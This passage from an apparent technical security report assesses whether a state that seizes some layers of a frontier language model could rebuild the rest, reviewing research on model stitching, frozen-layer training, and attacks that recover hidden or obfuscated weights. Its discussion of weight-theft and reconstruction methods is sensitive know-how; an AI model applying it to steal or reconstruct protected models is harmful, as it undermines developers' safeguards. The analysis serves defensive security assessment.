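The most encouraging result comes from Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024), in *Generalization from Starvation*. They joined the lower part of Mistral 7B to the upper part of Llama 3.1 8B, which a different company trained with a different tokenizer, and also joined pairs within the OPT and Pythia families. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they trained the linear map on next-token prediction. The joined models wrote grammatical sentences, and over a range of joining depths their losses were slightly higher than the average of the two originals. A joined model may therefore have done better or worse than the weaker original.

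In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) found almost the opposite. They used least squares to fit maps between Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on about 1.55 million pairs of matching tokens, then tested the joined model on 100 questions from the MMLU exam.

| Where the models join | Qwen into Llama | Llama into Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way up | 0% | 0% |
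| one layer before the end | 67% | 0% |
| after the last layer | 70% | 58% |

The joined models scored zero, worse than guessing, because they wrote fragments of rare words instead of answers. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the two models share the geometry of their output space but that the deeper computation does not transfer. If that held generally, a donor model would be useless at any of the three stage boundaries in an 80-layer model, which fall a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up.

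The studies' different methods may explain most of the conflict. A least-squares fit reduces the total error in the vector, so it can lose small components that the receiving layers depend on. Training on predictions penalises dropping those components. The exam is also a harsher test than average loss on ordinary text, because a joined model has to write an answer letter to score on the exam but can lower its average loss by predicting common words. Still, the later study shows that even a few million well-matched vectors do not guarantee a working join in the middle of the stack.

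*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results for joins in the middle. Its two models differ in design but match in almost everything else. Tulu-Pythia-6.9B is a transformer, while RWKV-4-Raven-7B replaces attention with a running summary of earlier tokens. Both have 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and the same tokenizer, and their developers trained both on the same 825 GiB of English text, then to follow instructions. The researchers kept both models frozen and trained a nonlinear connecting network of 268.5 million parameters. They tried joins in both directions at four depths, using two sets of school science questions.

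All 16 results for the joined models were significantly below those of Pythia, the stronger of the two original models, which scored 65.3% and 81.0% on the two question sets. RWKV scored 61.8% and 67.0%. Five layers of Pythia followed by 27 of RWKV scored 62.2% and 69.2%, not significantly different from RWKV alone. Only one joined model significantly beat RWKV, on one question set, and its advantage disappeared under another method of scoring the answers.

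The joined models also predicted unfamiliar text badly. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 11 for RWKV and 16 for Pythia, but 45 and 94 for the two models joined after the fifth layer. Kotama and colleagues had trained the connecting network only on short instructions and answers. A plain linear map fitted to Wikipedia text lowered the perplexity of 45 to 22, so the narrow training text caused some of the damage. A state could avoid that mistake, but 22 is still twice RWKV's perplexity.

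### Different tokenizers and different training text

When two models split text into different tokens, their vectors don't line up one to one. *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) gives the example "The unbelievable result." Qwen3 splits it into four tokens and Ministral-3 into six, because Ministral-3 breaks "unbelievable" into "unbel", "iev" and "able". If Qwen3 supplies the lower layers, Ministral-3's upper layers need vectors for "unbel" and "iev", and Qwen3 has none that end there. The paper's method fills both positions with the vector for "The", the last point where both models had a token boundary. When Ministral-3 supplies the lower layers, the method uses the vector at the end of "able" for "unbelievable".

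Such repairs keep the computation running but lose information. Gorbett and Jana tested 34 pairs of models, connecting one model's final vectors to the other's output layer, and had two AI judges rate the resulting text out of ten. Among the 23 pairs of larger models, the rating correlated strongly (r = 0.90) with the share of tokens that the two tokenizers placed identically. The best pairs scored between 3.9 and 4.7, about 60–70% of what good single models scored. Every pairing of Google's Gemma with another developer's model failed. The direction of the connection also mattered. Mistral NeMo's vectors scored 4.1 with Qwen 2.5 14B's output layer, but Qwen's vectors scored only 1.9 with Mistral NeMo's, although the tokenizer overlap was the same.

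The effect of training data is harder to isolate because the cleanest middle joins used models trained on the same text. Gorbett and Jana recount a 2020 result by Roeder and colleagues that models with the same architecture, objective and data learn representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. The result no longer applies when any of these differ, as they would between a joint government project and an open-weight donor. One such difference is later training for conversation. Chen and colleagues took directions that make one Gemma model follow formatting instructions and transferred them to the other, where they worked poorly. They suspect that their map failed on the special markers that separate turns in a chat, which never occur in the web text used to fit it.

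### When a join works for the wrong reason

Several researchers doubt that a successful stitch shows two models to be similar. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (*Model Stitching*, 2023) joined layers of small image networks and got high accuracy even when the layers were far apart in depth, as long as the sending layer came later than the receiving one. They suspect that the connecting layer had found vectors that gave the right answers but differed from those the receiving layers normally get. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) shows that a connecting layer trained on the final task can produce vectors that work well but are far from anything the receiving network saw in training. Kotama and colleagues report that Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) joined networks for images to networks for birdsong, and even got a join to work from randomly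 generated clusters of vectors.

The criticism matters even to a government that only wants a working model and doesn't care whether the two models work alike internally, because it limits what one can infer from a successful experiment. Successful small-scale joins are weak evidence that two frontier models have compatible layers, and they don't show that the borrowed block contributed anything. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a block that receives unfamiliar vectors may add little of use while the original vector passes through mostly intact. The joined model could then score well because of the donor alone. The fair test is whether it beats the donor, since the state could have run the donor without seizing anything.

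### What a donor adds to each stage

In most of these experiments the researchers could choose where to cut both models. *KLAS* (2026) joined Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.2 3B and got slightly better answers by choosing joints where the two models' layers make similar next-token predictions than by counting layers. A state can choose the cut only in the donor model, because the site boundary fixes the cut in the seized one.

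With site A, the state would run layers 1 to 20 of the seized model and finish in the donor. The map between the two models is easiest to fit here, because the state can compute the true vectors on both sides of the join for any text. But the state has little to gain from this join. The arrangement resembles the five Pythia layers followed by 27 RWKV layers, which did about as well as RWKV alone. A frontier model's first quarter may well compute things that the donor's first quarter does not, but the donor's upper layers were not trained to use them.

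With site D, the donor would supply everything up to the join and the seized layers 61 to 80 would finish the prediction. The state could not fit this map by matching vectors, because it lacks the layers that produce the true vectors after layer 60. It would have to train the map on next-token prediction, as Baek and colleagues did, and they found that joins got worse as the receiving layers got later. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem with stored attention data. An early translation error spreads through many layers, but a late one leaves too few layers to correct it. Even with a perfect map, the predictions would be based on the donor's processing of the text. In Gorbett and Jana's main comparison, the score depended mainly on the model that produced the vectors. Qwen's final vectors read through Llama's output layer scored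 68%, compared with 70% for Qwen alone and 58% for Llama alone, while Llama's vectors read through Qwen's output layer scored only 48%.

Sites B and C need two maps, which together have about 67 million parameters if the donor is half as wide. The donor also has to supply the layers at both ends of the stack. None of the experiments described here put one model's layers between two parts of another. The state would have no true input vectors for the seized block, so it would have to train both maps together on next-token prediction. That training could easily settle on maps that carry the donor's vectors through the block as little changed as possible, which would leave the state with the donor model, made somewhat worse by the two joins.

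All of this evidence comes from small models. The largest model in the middle joins described above has nine billion parameters, and no test at frontier scale has been published. Joins could work better or worse at that scale. A frontier model presumably computes more features that a donor lacks, which would make the join less useful. But "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) holds that models become more alike inside as they grow, which would make the map easier to fit. The result also depends on how close the best open-weight donors are to the frontier, since a donor almost as good as the seized model would lack few of its features.

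A poor joined model might still be a useful starting point for training. Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit with sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's vectors into interpretable features. An autoencoder trained on Pythia 70M worked badly when they transferred it to Pythia 160M through the map. But training a new autoencoder to a high standard took 30–50% less computing when they started from the transferred one instead of random weights, even counting the computing needed to make the map. Autoencoders are much simpler than layers of a language model, so the percentage may not carry over. A state that took this route would be retraining the donor's layers to fit the seized ones, as well as stitching them together.

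## Can the missing layers be trained while the seized ones stay frozen?

If no donor model fits, the state could give the 60 missing layers random weights and train them on public text while keeping the 20 seized layers frozen. Engineers often train new parts around a frozen language model, for example so that it can answer questions about pictures. But in most of those projects, the frozen part was a complete, working model. The state would have only a quarter of a model, which could not generate text by itself.

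### How the error signal gets through a frozen block

Suppose the state has site D, which holds layers 61 to 80 and the output layer. It adds a new embedding table and new layers 1 to 60. In each training step, text passes up through the new layers, and their output vector h enters the seized block. The block turns h into a vector y, from which the output layer makes a prediction with some error L. To adjust a weight w in one of the new layers, the training program has to know how w affects L. The chain rule of calculus splits that effect into three factors:

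∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂h · ∂h/∂w

The first factor is how the error changes with the block's output, the second is how that output changes with the block's input, and the third is how the input changes with w. The program can compute the second factor from the seized weights without altering them. Freezing a block therefore stops only the updates to its own weights, and the error signal still reaches the layers below it.

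With site A, the new layers sit above the block, so the error signal reaches them without passing through it, and the backward computation can stop at layer 21. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Semantic-Aware Layer-Freezing Approach to Computation-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Language Models* that the backward computation for shallow layers depends on the computation for deeper ones, so it gets shorter only if the frozen layers are at the bottom. With site B or C, there are new layers on both sides of the block, and the error signal has to pass through the block to reach the ones beneath it.

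The method works on a large scale. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) trained an image network from random weights by backpropagating the error through a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters.

A signal that arrives may still not be very useful. At the start of training, new layers beneath the block send it nearly random vectors, and its response to them has little to do with what it did in the original model. At sites B and C, the layers above the block are also random, so the signal is already noisy when it enters the block from the top.

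Part of the gradient passes through the block unchanged because of the residual stream. Since y equals h plus the block's 20 changes, ∂y/∂h always includes a direct term that does not depend on the seized weights. But this direct path also lets the new layers learn to predict text with little help from the block, so a falling error, like a successful stitch, wouldn't show that the seized layers were contributing.

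### When to release the seized weights

The state could keep the block frozen throughout, freeze it at first and release it later, or train all 80 layers together from the beginning.

Training all the layers together gives the old and new ones the most freedom to fit each other, but it can destroy what made the seized block useful. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses a simple case, in which a new final layer with random or zero weights is added to a trained network. The new layer's predictions are far off at first, and the updates to the trained layers depend on its current weights, so the trained layers shift to suit a layer that has not learned anything yet. This distorts their features, the properties of the input they have learned to detect, and the network does worse on data unlike the examples it is training on. In the state's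 case, 60 new layers would affect the updates to 20 trained ones.

A developer can limit the damage by training the new layer first, with the rest frozen, and then unfreezing everything. The paper proves that this protects the features in a simplified setting where the trained features are already perfect. It presents the proof as only a first step, since there would be no reason to unfreeze perfect features. The analysis also covers only a single new layer, which a developer can fit quickly. A state would have to train 60 layers before it could safely unfreeze the seized block, and by then it might have done most of the work of building a model.

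Keeping the block frozen permanently protects its features and saves some computing, but the new layers may never fit it properly. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* with an eight-layer network that sorts photographs into 500 classes. They froze the first few layers of a trained network, reset the rest to random weights and retrained them on the same photographs. With one or two layers frozen, the rebuilt network was as accurate as the original. With three to six frozen it was less accurate, and accuracy fell most with four or five.

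Yosinski and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to fragile co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other while training together, and the new upper layers could not relearn that fit while the lower ones were frozen. The drop disappeared when the researchers let the kept layers train as well.

The result may not carry over to a state that seized site A, even though two layers of eight is the same share of the network as site A's 20 of 80. The first layers of image networks detect simple things such as edges and patches of colour, and networks trained on quite different tasks learn nearly the same first layers. Layers 1 to 20 of a large language model probably do something much more particular to that model. The experiment also doesn't show that keeping the layers saved any work, because the second round of training lasted as long as the first, at least in the version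 that unfroze the kept layers.

Freezing reduces quality much less when the layers above the frozen ones are already trained. In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) froze the lower layers of BERT and RoBERTa, two early transformers with 12 or 24 layers, and adapted the rest to standard language tests. Training roughly the top quarter to two-fifths of the layers was enough to reach 90% of the full quality on most tests. But those layers already worked with the frozen ones below and only had to adjust to a new task, whereas a state's new layers would start from random weights.

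### Restarting layers in BERT

Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, measured the value of individual trained layers in the 12-layer version of BERT. They replaced the weights of some layers with random numbers, then trained the whole network on one of three narrow tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, whether a paragraph answers a question, or whether a sentence is grammatical.

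Restarting a single layer had little effect on any task, except that restarting the first layer hurt the grammar scores. Tamkin and colleagues offer two explanations. The layers may duplicate much of each other's information, or the two intact neighbours may guide the new layer by fixing its input and the output it should produce. If the second explanation is right, the result depends on having both neighbours. With a seized stage, at most two of the missing layers, one just below the stage and one just above it, would touch an intact layer. The other 58 or 59 would touch only new layers.

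In a version of the experiment much closer to the seizure, Tamkin and colleagues kept three consecutive layers, a quarter of the network, and reset the other nine to random weights. They tried every possible block of three, training each network on 5,000 examples. Early blocks generally helped more than late ones, though the middle layers gave an added boost on the film review and grammar tasks. At least for these tasks, then, a quarter of a trained network can be a better start than nothing.

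The same paper also reports that shuffling BERT's layers before training left the network, on average, barely better than a randomly initialised one. Most of the value of trained layers therefore comes from how they work in sequence. This partly helps the state, because the 20 layers of the seized stage are still in their original order, but the links between that stage and the other three are gone.

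How much the kept layers helped also depended on the amount of training data. With 500 examples, the network relied on the trained middle and later layers. With up to 50,000, more of the benefit came from the early layers, possibly because the network had enough data to learn substitutes for the others. A state rebuilding a frontier model would train on trillions of tokens, so the small-data results probably overstate how useful a middle or late stage would be.

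These experiments were easier than the state's task in several ways. Tamkin and colleagues never erased the embedding table, which a state would have only if it held site A. They let every layer train, so the kept layers could adapt to the new ones. Choosing between two labels can also require far less of a language model's knowledge than writing a program or a proof. BERT has only 110 million parameters, and the experiments did not test whether it could still predict missing words, the task it was originally trained on.

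### Restarting part of every layer in Llama 3 8B

A newer experiment had a much worse outcome, but it gave the new weights hardly any chance to learn. In *Taylor Unswift*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) propose a way to publish a language model while hiding some of its weights. Their method, TaylorMLP, converts part of each feed-forward network into different numbers that give almost the same answers but run several times more slowly. To check whether an outsider could recover the hidden weights, they reset them to random values and tried to train them back.

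In Llama 3 8B, the hidden part was 1.31 billion weights spread over all 32 layers, about a sixth of the model. The other weights kept their trained values. The researchers trained the damaged model to imitate the original's predictions on ordinary web text, then measured its perplexity on Wikipedia articles. The original scored 12.72, while the repaired model scored about 257 according to the results table, or 266 according to the text beside it. When asked to fill gaps in a passage, the repaired model repeated one meaningless word.

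They also tried to repair two smaller models by training on the questions and answers of four standard tests. Mistral 7B averaged 8% on those tests, down from 46% when intact, and Microsoft's Phi-2 averaged 10%, down from 39%.

In the test by Wang and colleagues, who were proposing the protection, a small training effort did not make up for the loss of a sixth of the weights. The imitation training used only 35,600 web texts, each of them once. At a few hundred tokens per text, that is perhaps 15 million tokens, or about a millionth of what Meta used to train Llama 3. With the batch size they list, training would have lasted fewer than 600 steps. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a government could achieve with months of training.

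TaylorMLP also damages part of every layer, whereas a seized stage has some layers complete and lacks the rest entirely. Llama's attention weights, its embedding and output layer, and part of every feed-forward network were intact, and the researchers had the complete original to imitate. The state would have none of these for its 60 missing layers.

### New parts around a complete model

Projects that give a language model a new kind of input are the most successful examples of training through frozen layers. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained an image network on about three million captioned pictures. The network turns each picture into two vectors of the same length as the model's token vectors, which they placed in front of the text like two extra words.

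The researchers then asked the system questions about new pictures, a task it had never practised, and it answered 29.5% correctly. Shown a picture of an aeroplane and asked who invented it, it could name the Wright brothers. The training captions had replaced people's names with general words, so that fact must have come from the frozen language model. When the researchers trained the language model along with the image network, accuracy dropped to 24.0%, and when they trained everything from random weights, it was zero.

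A version that saw only black images during training still scored 26.2%, so most of the score came from what the language model could guess from the question. The picture added about three points. The language model in this experiment had its embedding table, every layer and its output layer intact. A seized stage could not make up for a weak new part in this way, because it cannot process a question by itself.

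In *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates*, Yue, Singla and colleagues built smaller stand-ins for large Llama models so that they could train vision encoders for those models with less compute. They replaced a run of consecutive layers with one trainable layer and trained it on about a million instructions, some with pictures, while the other layers stayed frozen. They also tested the stand-ins on the MMLU exam, which makes them useful evidence here.

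| Original model | Original layers kept | Layers replaced by one | MMLU, original | MMLU, stand-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B (80 layers) | 1–40 and 80 | 39 | 82.6% | 80.8% |
| Llama 8B (32 layers) | 1–17 and 32 | 14 | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| Llama 8B | 1–12 and 32 | 19 | 68.4% | 25.4% |
| Llama 8B | 1–6 and 32 | 25 | 68.4% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3B (28 layers) | 1–16 and 28 | 11 | 60.7% | 58.9% |
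| Llama 3B | 1 and 13–28 | 11 | 60.7% | 26.6% |

With the first half of the 70B model in place, one new layer could replace 39 of the original layers and the exam score barely changed, but the HellaSwag score fell from 86.9% to 70.4%. With only the first 12 or the first 6 layers of the 8B model, the replacement did no better than guessing.

Among these, the version of Llama 8B with six early layers is the closest to site A, since it kept roughly the bottom fifth of the stack. It also kept the last layer and the output layer, which site A lacks, and its new layer started as a copy of one the researchers had removed. But a state would add many new layers instead of one and train them on far more text, so the collapse doesn't show that site A is useless. The success with the 70B model is no guide to a seizure either, because that model kept 41 original layers, twice as many as any one site would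 hold.

Yue and colleagues' results also complicate the case for freezing. Their system scored 58.8% on MMBench, a set of questions about pictures, when they trained only the image network and kept Llama 70B frozen, and 71.8% when they trained both. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues had found the opposite, probably because they trained on captions and tested on questions, whereas Yue and colleagues trained on instructions that resembled the tests. Unfreezing a block seems to help with tasks like those in training and to hurt with others. A state would train on a broad mix of public text, which should reduce the harm, but the abilities it most wants back may be the ones public text exercises least.

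In a further test, Yue and colleagues also let early layers of the 3B stand-in train. The system got better at answering questions about pictures, but its image network then worked badly when they plugged it into the original Llama 3B. After a single pass over the training data, the unfrozen layers had moved away from the original's internal vectors. The state doesn't have the full original model, so this would matter only if it expected to capture a second stage later, which would still fit a frozen block but probably not an unfrozen one.

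### Where the new layers go

*LLaMA Pro* (2024), from researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Tencent and other institutions, inserted eight new layers among the 32 frozen layers of Llama 2 7B and trained only the new ones on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. This took about 2,830 GPU-hours. The share of HumanEval programming problems that the model solved rose from 13% to 29%. Freezing the old layers protected what the model already knew, and its MMLU score rose by one point. Code Llama 7B, for which Meta trained all the weights of the same base model on 500 billion tokens, solved 34% of the programming problems but scored only 31% on MMLU, against 47% for Llama 2 7B.

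Each new layer started as a copy of an existing layer with two of its matrices set to zero, so at first it added nothing to the residual stream. The enlarged model therefore gave the same answers as the original before training began, and training only had to improve it. If a state started its 60 new layers the same way, the vectors would pass through them unchanged, as if the missing layers had been skipped, and the state would begin training with a model that doesn't work.

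*LLaMA Pro* also varied where the eight layers went, this time training on legal text. The first column of scores averages five general language tests, on which the original Llama 2 7B averages about 58. The second is for a test of spotting unfair contract terms.

| Position of the eight new layers | General tests | Law test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| spread among the original layers | 56.7 | 75.1 |
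| all above the original layers | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| all below the original layers | 29.4 | 0.8 |

With the new layers at the bottom, the model scored at about the level of guessing on the general tests, even though it had started as a working model and kept all 32 original layers, frozen, above the new ones. The paper suggests that changes at the bottom disturb the model's foundation and that the errors spread upwards. A state with site D could face the same problem, because it would also have to train new layers beneath a frozen block, and it would not have a working model to start from. But the paper gives only one result for each arrangement, so a badly chosen training setting could have caused the low scores.

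Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also trained a new part beneath a frozen model, and theirs worked. That may be because their image network only put two extra vectors in front of the text, while the words still went through the original embedding and layers. In *LLaMA Pro*, every word had to pass through the new bottom layers first, as it would with the state's new layers.

### One missing layer and sixty missing layers

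The deletion tests showed that a model missing one layer usually still works if the rest is complete. A replacement layer therefore has to make only one small change to a working model. The neighbouring layers determine the vectors it receives and roughly what it should add to them. This explains why losing a layer did BERT so little harm, and it probably holds for larger models too.

With 60 layers missing, the state starts with a model whose error is close to that of an untrained one. It has to teach the new layers grammar, facts, arithmetic and most of what else a language model learns, and the seized block can't help with much of this. At site D, the block still needs vectors like those from the original layer 60. Many different stacks of 60 layers could predict text well, but few would produce vectors in that form. In ordinary training the upper layers would adapt to the lower ones.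 A frozen block can't, so the constraint could slow the new layers' training, as it did in the middle of Yosinski and colleagues' image network. Site A avoids this problem because its block already receives the right vectors, and the new layers above can use its output in any way that works.

A direct test would keep 20 consecutive layers of an 80-layer open-weight model, reinitialize the other 60 at random and train on public text, once with the block frozen throughout and once with it unfrozen partway through. A third run would start all 80 layers at random. Comparing the number of tokens each run needed to reach the same perplexity would show how much training the block saved. None of the experiments above did this. Tamkin and colleagues came closest by keeping a quarter of BERT, but they measured accuracy on yes-or-no tasks after a few thousand examples, not how much training it takes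 to rebuild a language model.

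## Which missing stage is hardest to rebuild?

Nobody has published that test, but researchers who study model theft have run many similar ones. They replace a few layers of a trained model with random weights and measure how much of the original's ability an outsider can recover by training. They also vary the depth of the replaced layers, so their results help show whether some parts of the model are harder to rebuild than others.

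### Hiding a few layers from the customer

A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company may want to run a language model on its own machines, but the model's developer doesn't want the hospital to copy the weights. Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read, though running a whole large model there would be far too slow. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore asked which few layers the developer should put in the protected area.

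The attacker in their experiments has the weights of all the other layers and knows the architecture of the hidden ones. It can send text to the complete model and record both the answers and the vectors that the hidden layers put out. It then resets the hidden layers to random weights and trains on about 51,000 examples, half of them exam questions from MMLU's practice material and half general instructions. Huang and colleagues tried three ways of training:

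- The attacker trains the entire model, including the layers it already had, to give the original's answers.
- The attacker trains only the new layers towards those answers and keeps the others frozen.
- The attacker trains only the new layers to reproduce the recorded vectors, and does not run the other layers at all.

The share of performance regained is the ratio of the rebuilt model's score to the original's, averaged over sixteen tests of common sense, reading, factual knowledge, code, maths and general ability.

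With the first method on Llama 2 70B, the attacker regained 77.9% when only the last layer was hidden. When the first two layers were hidden, the attacker regained 21.9%, about the same as when all 80 were hidden (22.8%). With the other two methods, the attacker regained between 77% and 78% when the last layer was hidden and between 22% and 23% when the first two were.

### A score of 22% is guessing

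The 22% recovery overstates how much of the model was regained, because many of the tests are multiple-choice and random guessing earns points on those. The raw scores for Llama 2 70B show this.

| Test | Original | Last two layers hidden | First two layers hidden | All layers hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical common sense (two options) | 80.7% | 79.1% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| MMLU (four options) | 63.1% | 63.6% | 23.2% | 23.0% |
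| Trivia questions | 73.5% | 52.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K maths problems | 53.2% | 27.8% | 0% | 0% |
| HumanEval programming | 25.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% |

With the first two layers hidden, the rebuilt model scored at chance on questions where it could guess and zero on questions where it had to write an answer. The useful range of the score therefore runs from about 23% (guessing) to 100% (the original model), and the attacker who lacked only the last layer got about 71% of the way up that range.

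Huang and colleagues conclude that hiding two early layers protects the model about as well as hiding all of it. That holds for their attacker, but the attacker's score can't fall below the level of guessing, so it doesn't show whether two layers are easier to rebuild than 80. Rebuilding two layers might take ten times as much training as the attacker used, and rebuilding 80 might take a hundred thousand times as much, yet the attacker would score 22% in both cases.

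### Moving the hidden layer up the stack

Huang and colleagues then hid one layer of Llama 2 7B at a time, testing every second one of its 32 layers, which the table numbers from 0. The share regained is the rebuilt model's average score divided by the original's average. Guessing therefore scores about 31%, compared with 26% under the other method for this model. The last column shows the model's loss after the reset but before any training.

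| Hidden layer | Share regained | MMLU | GSM8K | Loss before training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none (original) | 100% | 45.8% | 20.2% | – |
| 0 | 30.8% | 24.3% | 0% | 11.1 |
| 14 | 31.9% | 27.5% | 0% | 11.1 |
| 16 | 36.9% | 43.2% | 0% | 10.4 |
| 20 | 51.0% | 49.4% | 0% | 8.9 |
| 24 | 68.9% | 49.7% | 0.8% | 6.1 |
| 30 | 86.2% | 50.6% | 15.8% | 3.1 |
| all | 31.4% | 24.5% | 0% | 11.2 |

Hiding any single layer up to about layer 14 left the attacker at the level of guessing. Past that point, the deeper the hidden layer, the more of the original model's performance the attacker recovered. MMLU recovered first and even passed the original's score, probably because half of the training examples were exam questions of the same kind. Maths recovered last, and an attacker with 31 of the 32 original layers, missing only layer 24, still solved fewer than 1% of the maths problems.

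The turning point differed between models. In Mistral 7B, which also has 32 layers, the attacker stayed close to guessing until the hidden layer was about the 24th. In Microsoft's Phi-2 and the smaller Phi-1.5, Huang and colleagues hid two layers at a time, and the attacker stayed close to guessing only when the first pair was hidden. With the second pair hidden, the attacker regained about 56%. Scaled to the 80-layer example, the turning point would fall inside site A for a model like Phi-2, near the top of site B for one like Llama 2 7B, and at the boundary between sites C and D for one like Mistral.

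OPT-350M, a Meta model with 350 million parameters, did not follow this pattern. The attacker regained between 81% and 91% wherever the hidden pair was. The lowest figures were for the middle of the stack, and the figure for the first pair was 89%. This is a weak counterexample because the intact model was hardly better than guessing, scoring 26% on MMLU, and an attacker with every layer hidden still "regained" 61%. But it shows that early layers are not always the hardest to replace. Huang and colleagues treat it as a limit of their method, which works less well on small models.

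### Random layers do more harm than missing ones

These results seem to conflict with the deletion tests, in which a model could usually lose a middle layer and keep most of its ability. When Huang and colleagues replaced a single layer in the lower half of Llama 2 7B and trained the replacement, the model's score fell to chance.

The starting point probably explains much of the difference. A deleted layer leaves the vector slightly incomplete, but a random layer adds a large, meaningless vector to it, and every later layer takes the result as input. The loss column lists 11.1 for the model with one random early layer, which is worse than the loss of about 10.4 that Llama 2 would get from uniform random guessing.

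The loss before training also predicted the share regained, with a correlation of −0.98 across the positions in Llama 2 7B. SOLID, a proposed protection method, relies on this. It hides layers from the bottom up until the loss is within 5% of a fully random model's, so the developer can choose them without running any attacks. Huang and colleagues, who proposed it, argue that training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values when there is little data relative to the number of weights. A state that trained on trillions of tokens would be well outside that case.

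The attacker would probably have done better by leaving layer 10 out than by training a replacement from random weights, though Huang and colleagues don't report that comparison. The attacker could also have started with a layer that added nothing, as *LLaMA Pro* did. Some of the apparent difficulty of rebuilding the lower-middle layers therefore comes from a poor choice of starting weights. The first layer is different, because the deletion tests also showed that models need it.

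### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why early layers should be harder to replace. They study a simplified transformer in which each layer only does this:

φ(X) = X + A·X

X is a table whose rows are the tokens' vectors, and A is the table of attention weights, whose rows each sum to one. Multiplying X by A replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, so every layer pulls the tokens closer together.

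X consists of a part that all the tokens share and the differences between them. In the proof, each layer doubles the shared part but multiplies the differences by at most 1 + β, where β is between 0 and 1 and depends on how large the weights can be.

Suppose the attacker replaces the layer a fraction α of the way up a stack of L layers. The new layer almost certainly leaves some shared part, however small, and the (1 − α)L layers above it multiply that part by 2^((1−α)L). Over the whole stack, the differences can grow by at most (1 + β)^L. The shared part outgrows them if

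α < α* = 1 − log₂(1 + β)

With infinitely many layers, every token then ends up with the same vector, so the model can't distinguish between words. If β were 0.5, α* would be about 0.41, and replacing any layer in the bottom two-fifths would ruin the model. Above α*, some models and inputs avoid this collapse whatever weights the new layer has. Huang and colleagues call the layer at this threshold the transition layer.

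Real models differ from this one in several ways. They have a few dozen to over a hundred layers, so an error can grow only by a limited amount, and training can make it smaller. They also have feed-forward networks, which hold most of the weights and can push the tokens' vectors apart again. In a language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, but the formula lets it attend to every token.

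The same arithmetic also implies that an intact model of this kind would collapse on any text whose token vectors don't add up to exactly zero, so the theorem can't explain why the original works and the rebuilt model fails. It agrees with the pattern in Llama 2 7B, but Huang and colleagues found the turning points by experiment, not by calculating β. The evidence that early layers are harder to replace therefore comes from the experiments.

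### More access than a state, much less training

Huang and colleagues' attacker could collect the complete model's answers, record the exact vectors that the hidden layers produced, and use nearly all of the original weights. A seizing state would lack all three. Even with these advantages, the attacker could not replace two early layers out of 80. Training directly on the recorded vectors for 30 passes over the data also failed, which suggests that a recording of the traffic between sites would not make rebuilding trivial.

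Access to the model's answers probably matters most for rebuilding its final layers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that recovers a model's complete output layer using only queries. The attack works because the output layer turns a vector of a few thousand numbers into a much longer list of scores, and enough of these lists can be used to work out the matrix that produced them. A state with site A can't query the running model, so it would have to train its own output layer.

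But the attacker trained on very little text. The 51,000 examples, at up to 512 tokens each, contain at most 26 million tokens. Even counting all three passes over them for Llama 2 70B, the attacker used at most one token for every 25,000 that Meta used to train the model. The two hidden layers have about 1.7 billion weights, or about 65 for each token of distinct text, whereas Meta trained the full model on about 29 tokens per weight.

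The attacker used the same data when only the last layer was hidden, so the amount of data alone can't explain why the attack did so much worse on early layers. To find out whether more data would help, Huang and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama 2 7B with larger datasets.

| Training examples | Share regained, last layer hidden | Share regained, first layer hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51,000 | 86.5% | 25.3% |
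| 100,000 | 89.1% | 25.3% |
| 200,000 | 91.3% | 25.2% |
| 300,000 | 94.5% | 25.5% |
| 500,000 | 96.9% | 25.8% |

Ten times as much data nearly closed the gap for the last layer but barely helped for the first. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers can't easily defeat the protection with more data. It might also mean that all five points lie on the flat part of a curve that rises later. A model trained from scratch would also score at chance on these tests after about a billion tokens, then improve with more. Even if the attacker went through the largest set five times, it trained on less than a thousandth as much text as Llama 2 did.

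The researchers also chose a learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) that suits small adjustments to a finished model, which is low for layers that start from random weights. Tamkin and colleagues note that He and colleagues (2019) closed most or all of the gap between pretrained and randomly initialised image-recognition networks by training the randomly initialised ones for longer.

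A failed attack is weak evidence of security, because the next attacker may have a better method. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined several published schemes that disguise a model's weights before an untrusted chip computes with them. The designers had typically declared their schemes secure after showing that a few obvious attacks failed. Zhou and colleagues found a single attack that recovered good copies of the models from several of the schemes. SOLID hides layers instead of disguising weights, but the evidence for its security is also that the attacks tried against it failed.

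### Holding the first, a middle or the last stage

The results for single hidden layers suggest that a state would do best with site A, because it would have the early layers, which were the hardest to replace, and lack the later ones, which were easier. With site D, it would lack the early layers instead.

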